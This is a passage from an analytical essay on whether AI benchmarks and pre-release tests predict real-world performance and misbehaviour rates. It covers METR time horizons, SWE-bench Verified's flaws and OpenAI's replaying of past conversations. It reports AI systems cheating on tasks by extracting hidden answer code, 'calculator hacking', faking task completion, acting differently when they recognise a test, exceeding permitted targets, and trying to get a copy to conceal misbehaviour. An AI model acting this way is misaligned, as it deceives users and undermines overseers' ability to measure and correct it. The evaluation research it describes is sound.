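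### Benchmarks that nobody meant as models of deployment

A critic could object that all this misunderstands benchmarks, which were meant for comparing methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. It gave researchers shared data and a narrow, well-defined problem, then scored their programs on data they had not seen. A later benchmark, MNIST, tests whether a system can recognise handwritten digits in small grey images, and for years it was useful for testing new techniques. It would be unfair to fault its makers because it poorly represents the handwriting a post office has to read.

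A designer may have good reason to avoid realism. Someone who wants to measure arithmetic might remove difficult wording from the questions, as a physicist removes air from a chamber to study how objects fall. More realistic questions would also test reading comprehension, which would make the result harder to interpret.

The objection holds for the designers, and it shows that a benchmark can be good without representing deployment. But it does not apply to people who use the score as a forecast. On Giere's view, a thing becomes a model when somebody uses it as one, so a manager who predicts her company's results from a digit benchmark has made the benchmark a model of her company, and probably a bad one.

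A benchmark can also predict performance on a job it doesn't resemble. An abstract puzzle could predict how well systems fill in tax forms if, across many systems, those that do well on one also do well on the other. Psychologists call this criterion validity, and Freiesleben says that people who use a benchmark as a proxy for real work should check for it. Under 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, but that alone doesn't show that the rest predict badly. However, users of an unrealistic benchmark need a record of successful predictions, because they can't argue from its likeness to the job.

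### One system, two time horizons

The same test results can also support very different conclusions depending on how reliable a system has to be. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, describes an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs systems on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. It then fits a curve that shows how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

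In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon from the same runs was only about 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on what happens when the system fails. Suppose a programmer needs 16 hours for a job, the system has an even chance of doing it correctly, and she can check its work in 2 hours. If she lets it try first and does the job herself when it fails, she spends 10 hours on average and saves 6. Someone who passes the work on unchecked can't use the 50% horizon to decide what is safe to delegate, because half of the jobs at that length would be wrong, and even at the 80% horizon one in five would be.

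A 50% chance of success also does not mean that a second attempt will usually succeed where the first failed. METR looked at tasks near the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI system from 2025, and found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to only about 58%, compared with 75% if it had an even chance on every task.

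METR does not report a 99% horizon, which is closer to what many users would need. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The horizons also apply only to certain kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. AI systems did worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Horizons also differ between fields, and METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen, partly because the systems' vision was poor.

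METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The figure for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", therefore shows mainly that the system has reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. The tasks could still distinguish weaker systems from one another, but not two systems that are both beyond that limit.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified also became less useful as systems improved. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark that included some impossible problems. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* said the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

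OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that its o3 system did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some of the automatic tests accepted only one way of writing a fix. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

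These 82 faults were probably there from the beginning, but they mattered less when systems were weaker. A system that solves 30% of the problems fails on 350, and the faulty problems can account for less than a quarter of those failures. A system that scores 80.9% fails on about 95, and the faulty problems could account for most of them. By then the benchmark could no longer distinguish between two strong systems, though it could still tell a strong system from a weak one.

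The audit also found that systems had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public projects, which developers use as training data. OpenAI had another AI system question three leading systems, including ones from Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The best score on the benchmark had risen by a similar number in the previous six months, 30 problems (6 percentage points).

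Tests that reject correct fixes make scores too low, and exposure to the answers in training makes them too high. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 500 problems, the tests wrongly reject 40 correct fixes, while the system passes another 40 problems only because it remembers the answers. The two errors cancel, and the score is right by accident. If somebody repairs the tests but leaves the answers in the training data, the score becomes 8 points too high.

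OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure can't be extended to the other 362 problems. The company also competes with the developers whose systems it questioned, although it reported the same fault in its own. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's conclusion concerns the most advanced systems at their current level, and leaves open whether the benchmark can still be used to compare much weaker ones. Anyone using it that way would first have to check how much of the benchmark those systems had seen.

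### Moving a score to another use

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a recurring argument in which a policy researcher says that benchmarks are broken and a machine-learning researcher replies that they have driven a decade of progress. He thinks both are right. The machine-learning researcher uses the score as a compass, to see whether the work is going in the right direction. The policy researcher objects to using it as a certificate that a system is ready. Mistakes happen when people start using a score for a new purpose without the evidence that purpose requires, and they rarely say that they are making the change.

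Suppose three systems misfile 8%, 10% and 12% of a hospital's letters. A benchmark that puts them in that order ranks them correctly. But if the hospital's limit is 5%, all three are unacceptable, and a report that calls the first one "the best system available" may lead the hospital to buy it anyway.

The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. According to Koyejo, a team that follows a misleading score during development usually wastes some of its own time and money. When a misleading score contributes to the release of a system that is not ready, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the test. The loss ratio can therefore be much higher for a release decision than for a development decision based on the same score. A company can at least try a system on a small scale before committing to it. Koyejo thinks that regulators are less able to do this, and that developers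 will optimise for whatever score a rule requires.

A change of use can reverse which errors are dangerous. A company buying a coding assistant should worry most about scores that are too high, as happens when a model has already seen the answers. Someone testing whether a system could write harmful software should worry most about scores that are too low, because faulty tests that reject working programs would make the system look less capable than it is. A benchmark known to err in one direction might therefore be acceptable for one of them but not the other.

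Benchmark makers cannot foresee all these uses. Wallis illustrates the challenge to adequacy for a purpose with the computer analysis of microbial communities, where some people produce the data and others use them. Benchmarks have the same division of labour. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that most people who draw conclusions from a benchmark did not build it, so they do not control many of the conditions that would make those conclusions valid.

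This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a benchmark's makers to certify it as adequate, since the makers would have to know every purpose in advance. It seems less serious for a user with a particular purpose, who can still ask whether the score is good enough for it, though she often lacks the information to answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that makers stay in close contact with users and explain their design choices. It would also help to publish the result for every question, as Desai and colleagues did, instead of only the total. The manager whose company writes financial software could then find the problems most like her own and see how few of the 500 they are.

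## Whether tests before release can predict failure rates in use

A developer can also test a new AI system on work that people have already given to an older one, much as the manager could have tested the coding system on her company's past bugs. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new system will break the company's rules or mislead its users.

OpenAI did not design its older tests to predict failure rates in use. For one of them, Challenging Prompts, it collects real conversations in which earlier systems misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable reply to 21% of the harassment prompts in that set, but only about 0.06% of its replies in ordinary use counted as harassment. The set shows how a system handles difficult cases, but by itself provides little information about how often such cases come up.

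### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe and test the newer method, which OpenAI published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current system. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
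2. Regenerate the next reply, using the new system instead of the old one.
3. Audit the new replies with an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Forecast the rates. The researchers fix the instructions for labelling each kind of misbehaviour and count how many of the new replies show it. That share is the forecast.
5. Check the forecasts after release by labelling the new system's real conversations in the same way.

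The replayed conversations are a model of the ones people will have with the new system. Because the replayed conversations are real, they also give the system fewer signs that it is being tested. The researchers don't have to guess which situations will cause trouble, as long as the sample is large enough to include those situations and the audit is good enough to detect the trouble.

### The study's design

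Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies.

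The forecasts for the older systems were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The team could not have adjusted these to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

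The team also registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast more accurately than someone who assumed that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2.
- It would forecast more accurately than the Challenging Prompts. To get forecasts from those, the team worked out how earlier systems' scores had related to their real rates and applied the same relationship to GPT-5.4's scores.
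- GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

### How far off a forecast is

The study mostly reports errors as ratios. If *f* is the forecast rate and *r* the real one, the symmetric multiplicative error is

$$\max\left(\frac{f}{r},\frac{r}{f}\right)$$

For harassment, the simulation forecast 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 63.4. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, which is about 1.7 here. A perfect forecast would have an error of 1.

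A ratio makes sense here because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. An error of 10 per 100,000 would hardly matter for invented facts, but it would be more than twice the actual rate of extremist content. Where the researchers found no cases, the ratio would be infinite or undefined, so they add half a case to every count and one reply to every total.

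A ratio does not show whether the forecast was too high or too low, and it is the same for a doubling from 2 to 4 cases as for one from 200 to 400. A decision-maker needs to know both the direction of the error and the number of cases involved.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7.

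### Predicting the direction of change

It is easiest to forecast whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Among cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content, because the Challenging Prompts do not test for other behaviours. When Williams and colleagues included the other behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

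Of the five cases that account for the difference between the simulation's 12 correct predictions and the Challenging Prompts' 7, three concern extremism. No system produced extremist content in response to the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 9.

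Predicting whether a failure rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself, much as a benchmark can rank systems correctly even when their scores are too high. The researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new systems, so an error that affected both equally cancelled out.

### Predicting the rate itself

The forecasts also rose and fell with the real rates. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the pairs, plotted on that scale, lay on a rising straight line.

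Anyone who knows which kinds of misbehaviour are common and which are rare will get a high correlation, so the simulation's result is less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

The results did not support the study's first hypothesis, which was a harder test. The simulation did better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so if neither method were really better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

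The score penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed number of cases, so mistakes about common behaviours matter most. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would invent facts in 127 of every 100,000 replies. The no-change forecast was 268, the rate for GPT-5.2, and the real rate was 322. Without this behaviour, the average score would have favoured the simulation. The researchers had at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 by mistake, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. They corrected the error even though this weakened the case for their own method.

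The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues point to the first group as the behaviours that matter most. But choosing those behaviours biases the comparison against the no-change forecast, which is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on every one of them, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

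The evidence for the second hypothesis is better but not conclusive. The simulation beat the Challenging Prompts for 6 of the 9 behaviours that both covered, with a *p*-value of 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the researchers had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmation. The correction made those forecasts stronger. For the forecasts they registered before the release, the *p*-value was 0.13.

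### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a system uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation wrongly predicted a fall. The no-change forecast, which assumed the rate would stay at 11.0, was too low by a factor of 3.2.

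Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the researchers later simulated that model's release. This is a single case, because the researchers knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and rarer problems would be harder to find.

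For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, as the third hypothesis predicted. The team assumed that it would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The calculation does not include the risk that the audit misses a behaviour that occurs ten or more times.

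### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers sampled them. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the failure rate in the replay differs from the real one, the simulated environment is probably the cause, because the system and the conversations are the same. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to see the effect of using older conversations.

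The two errors can partly cancel, as in the storm-surge model. If the environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.6, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.25. Fixing only the environment would make the forecast too high by a factor of 1.6.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect environment. They suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they say they have since fixed this.

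The fix may not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the company's next system in April, still described the method as experimental and said that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives for invented facts, the same behaviour that decided the first hypothesis.

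The conversations may also cause larger errors in future. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart and people used them in similar ways, yet the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same system than between one system and the next. Some of this weekly variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to its systems' instructions. The researchers used conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

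### Which decisions the forecasts can support

Whether these errors are tolerable depends on how far the forecast is from the limit. In the earlier hypothetical example, evaluators forecast 2 failures per 100,000 uses and knew how often such forecasts had been too low. The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 provide a real record of such errors. The real rate was more than 1.5 times the forecast for nine behaviours, and more than 5 times the forecast for one.

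| If the forecast is 2 per 100,000 and the limit is | The true rate exceeds the limit if it is more than | Share of GPT-5.4 forecasts that were this far too low | Highest loss ratio at which accepting makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times the forecast | 9 of 20 (45%) | about 1.2 |
| 10 | 5 times the forecast | 1 of 20 (5%) | 19 |

The forecast is of little use for deciding on a release if the limit is 3, but with a limit of 10 it may be good enough, provided that accepting an unsafe system would be no more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. One miss in 20 forecasts is a very rough guide to the long-run share of misses, which could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, even if the forecasts were independent. If accepting an unsafe system were 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the share would need to be below roughly 1%. To be 95% confident of that,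 evaluators would need about 299 forecasts in a row without such a miss.

All nine of the errors larger than 1.5 were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates for a release decision. Evaluators can correct for this if the bias is stable. For harassment, the real rate was 1.8 times the forecast for GPT-5.1, 1.9 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 times for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who used the first two ratios to correct the third forecast would have raised it from 36.5 to about 68, close to the real rate of 63.4. For help with violent crime, the real rate was 1.4 times the forecast, then 4 times, then equal to it, so no fixed correction would have worked.

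The forecasts are more suitable for deciding what to investigate. If a simulation predicts that a common kind of misbehaviour will become much more frequent, the developer can examine the replies before release, and a false alarm wastes only some time. OpenAI used the method mainly in this way for GPT-5.4. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the method as a check for worrying increases and says that OpenAI would have investigated larger ones. A test with errors of this size is reasonable for that purpose, as long as nobody treats a low forecast as proof that a problem has gone away, which would have been a mistake with calculator hacking.

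The method cannot support claims about very rare failures. OpenAI says that, in these experiments, the method could not be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the system acts as well as talks. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and the results depend on files and online services that have since changed. If researchers let an unreleased system run commands on live services, it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

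Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI system simulate the response to each command. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second system could see what had happened in the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of earlier commands and responses. It also had read-only access to online services.

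To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another AI system a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it which was real. At first it chose the simulated ending in only 11.6% of cases. When the simulator had all four kinds of help, the rate rose to 49.5%, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a large improvement in realism, but it does not show that the simulation gives the right rate of misbehaviour. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and the simulation never reproduces this. The judge's score would hardly change, because so few cases would differ. A better test is to compare the rates directly. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real tasks, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error. This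 is evidence that the environment was realistic, but it does not test whether tasks given to one system can predict how the next system will behave.

OpenAI has continued to use the method to compare systems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the consultancy Futurum, reports that Astra, released in September 2026, produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. This comparison is more reliable than a forecast of either system's rate, but only if the simulation is about equally realistic for both. It may be less realistic for Astra if Astra approaches a task differently, because the record of the original run then helps the simulator less.

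### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers usually cannot replay ChatGPT conversations because they are private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older OpenAI systems and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer systems. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two systems would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

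Some forecasts are off by much more than the average error of 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar analysis with five systems, in which 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the true rate could therefore easily be 2 or 50. The errors were far larger for six behaviours involving tool use and long tasks, such as lying about what a tool did. This is to be expected, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

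Outsiders also cannot normally read a system's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the system meant to deceive. Without the reasoning, the average WildChat error for the misalignment behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell much more for one behaviour, hiding uncertainty.

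WildChat is therefore good enough for an outside auditor who wants a rough idea of which chat failures are common, or who wants to check whether a developer's claim is wildly wrong. It is good enough to show that a system meets a limit on failure rates only if the forecast is very far below that limit. The results do not show how well WildChat works for other companies' systems, because all the real rates in the comparison came from OpenAI. WildChat also consists of conversations with OpenAI's older systems, so it may work better for OpenAI's newer systems than for its competitors' systems.

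### What a successful forecast would still leave out

A forecast and the rate measured after release could match and both be wrong, because the same AI grader labels the replies before and after release. Suppose 40 of every 100,000 replies contain a lie and the grader always misses half of them. The forecast and the measured rate are both 20 per 100,000, so the error is 1, which means a perfect match, but the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already checked for its system cards, and they acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect. For the coding agents, OpenAI tested a separate monitor on real transcripts that its staff had labelled. The monitor correctly flagged 97.6% of the serious cases but only 69% of the borderline ones.

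Graders that rely on a system's reasoning will become less accurate if that reasoning becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra's "monitorability", the degree to which a monitor can tell what a system is doing, is lower than Sol's. A forecast could then show deception falling when the grader had only become worse at detecting it, and the check after release would appear to confirm this.

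The main results also apply to only some uses of OpenAI's systems. The researchers used ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its systems. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that went through other companies' software. They filtered the real conversations the same way when they checked the forecasts, so the check doesn't show how well the method works on the conversations they excluded. A hospital with a business account, for example, would need separate evidence that the method works for its conversations.

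Most of the forecasts concern a single reply, and the replies in the main study continued conversations that an older system had helped to shape. In real use, the new system's first answer affects what the user writes next, so a slightly too agreeable system could lead a conversation in a direction the old one never did. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments, but they give no details.

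People may also use a new system for different things. The researchers warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what systems can do. If a new system can manage a company's accounts for a week without help and the old one could not, the old conversations will include few such jobs to replay. Developers could collect examples by releasing the system to a small group of users first, but those users would be exposed to failures that nobody had forecast.

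## When an AI system behaves differently because it is tested

An AI system can pick up signs that it is being tested and respond to them. Abdelnabi and Salem compare this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because someone is observing them, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*. Most of the errors described so far, by contrast, would occur whether or not the thing being tested could detect the test.

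A better test score is harder to interpret when an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested. If a shipbuilder changes a hull design and the model meets less resistance in the towing tank, the full-size ship will probably meet less resistance too. If a developer retrains an AI system and it misbehaves less in tests, it may be better behaved, or it may only be better at recognising tests.

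After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a system given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement may well be real, but six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the system is reliable in other settings. It told readers to consider such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a system's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested.

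### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a system whether a conversation is a test, checking whether its written reasoning mentions a test unprompted, or looking for changes in its behaviour. Awareness makes a test result misleading only if it changes how the system behaves. A driving test, for example, still shows how a careful driver drives if the driver knows it is a test but drives as usual.

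Williams and colleagues measured recognition and unprompted mentions in the same study that replayed old conversations to forecast failure rates. They collected GPT-5.2's work from real conversations, replayed conversations and six groups of conventional tests. Two groups tested alignment, meaning whether a system acts as its developers and users intend. One tested for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims, and the other for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score its work. The remaining four tested abilities such as mathematics and programming.

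The researchers gave each complete transcript to a separate run of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original reasoning for statements that the system was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
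|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

GPT-5.2 recognised the tests mainly from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. It also had the whole transcript and was asked directly whether the conversation was a test, so the high figures do not mean that it was considering this while it worked.

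Whether it matters that an AI system recognizes a test depends on the claim someone wants to make. For a claim about ability, it may not matter. Students know when they are taking an exam, and their marks can still show what they know. A test can likewise show what an AI system is able to do if the system does its best and solves the problems by the intended means. The 0% figure doesn't show that the capability tests went unnoticed, because the search covered only mentions of alignment tests. In SWE-bench, the programming benchmark, 29% of the runs contained metagaming.

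A system's recognition that it is being tested is a more serious problem for a claim about alignment, such as that the system does not deceive its users, because the test measures the behaviour that might change. Williams and colleagues also judged that awareness of being tested affected the system's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

Replayed conversations are clearly better than conventional tests for forecasting failure rates. A system might deceive users in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of the others. If it recognises 99% of conventional tests, those tests will show a deception rate of 0.1%. If it mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, as GPT-5.2 did, it will deceive users in about 9.5% of real conversations, and replayed conversations will show nearly the same rate.

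Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves like this imaginary system. A similar level of awareness also does not guarantee a good forecast, since the replay method had a large error on calculator hacking.

### Awareness that the reasoning does not mention

When an AI system mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, evaluators can easily count those mentions, and some have acted on them. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests put the system in extreme situations where it might commit blackmail or attempt murder. The system often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a similar case from an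 Anthropic report, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading system's alignment.

A low count of replies that show awareness of being tested is weak evidence that a system can't distinguish tests from real conversations. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight systems and found, in each one's internal calculations, a signal that separated the two. Given a random test question and a random real message, the signal correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time. But when the systems answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, at most 6.1% of each system's replies showed awareness of being tested, and the signal hardly predicted which replies would.

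Signs that a system recognizes a test may partly reflect format, because benchmark questions look different from ordinary chat. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 37 open-weight systems. One system could tell test transcripts from real ones 68% of the time. Its accuracy was only 51%, about the same as guessing, on prompts where test-like wording no longer went with an actual test, so it had mostly learned what a benchmark looks like.

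Outside researchers may also be unable to see all of a system's reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that its researchers could see only part of the reasoning text from most of the systems they studied. A system may have recognised a test even if its visible reasoning never mentions one.

### Which way behaviour changes

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 systems 200 harmful requests and varied the surrounding text to see whether the systems' behaviour changed. On average, the systems complied with 18.0% of the requests with the original wording, 13.2% when the text said that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

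Telling the systems that the situation was real seems to have made them more cautious, and so does telling them that it was hypothetical. If they had behaved well only for examiners, the claim that the situation was real should have made them more compliant. Calling the situation hypothetical did make a few systems more compliant, one of them by 30 percentage points. Only 21 of the 140 changes that the researchers tested were statistically significant, and only one was significant when the replies were graded by a cruder method.

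The systems that were best at recognising tests were also the least affected by changes in wording. This is some evidence that a system can recognise tests without exploiting them. However, the systems were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and reading a sentence about a grader is not the same as a system recognising a test on its own.

Researchers can test the effect of recognition more directly by strengthening or weakening the system's internal signal that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from weakening this signal in that system. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little. Anthropic suggested that the system might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggested. Alternatively, wondering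 whether a request is a test might be part of how the system recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with real requests.

Nayan and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller system from Meta's Llama family. When they pushed the signal towards "test", the system became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Evaluators therefore can't assume that tests always make a system look safer than it is, and they can't correct every score by the same amount.

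### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A capability score is also hard to interpret if the system does not solve its tasks by the intended means. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a system as cheating when it gets a better result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public system it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

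METR's estimate of the system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

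A smaller example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a system attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if testers leave out those five attempts. Nobody knows how many of the five it could have solved honestly. The 60% figure would be about right only if the system cheated as often on tasks it could solve honestly as on tasks it couldn't.

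METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. All of them depend on detecting the cheating, and the highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even before that, only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a system cheats.

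The lowest figure is the most relevant to how much honest work the system can do, although it may be an underestimate. METR concluded that the system could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

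METR found the system's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later system misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since that system might have learned to avoid detection. Taken too far, this reasoning would make every result a cause for concern. But METR has a specific reason to worry about concealment, because in some incidents OpenAI reported, the system tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell real improvement from better concealment, which a conventional test before release does not provide.

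### A system that kept trying

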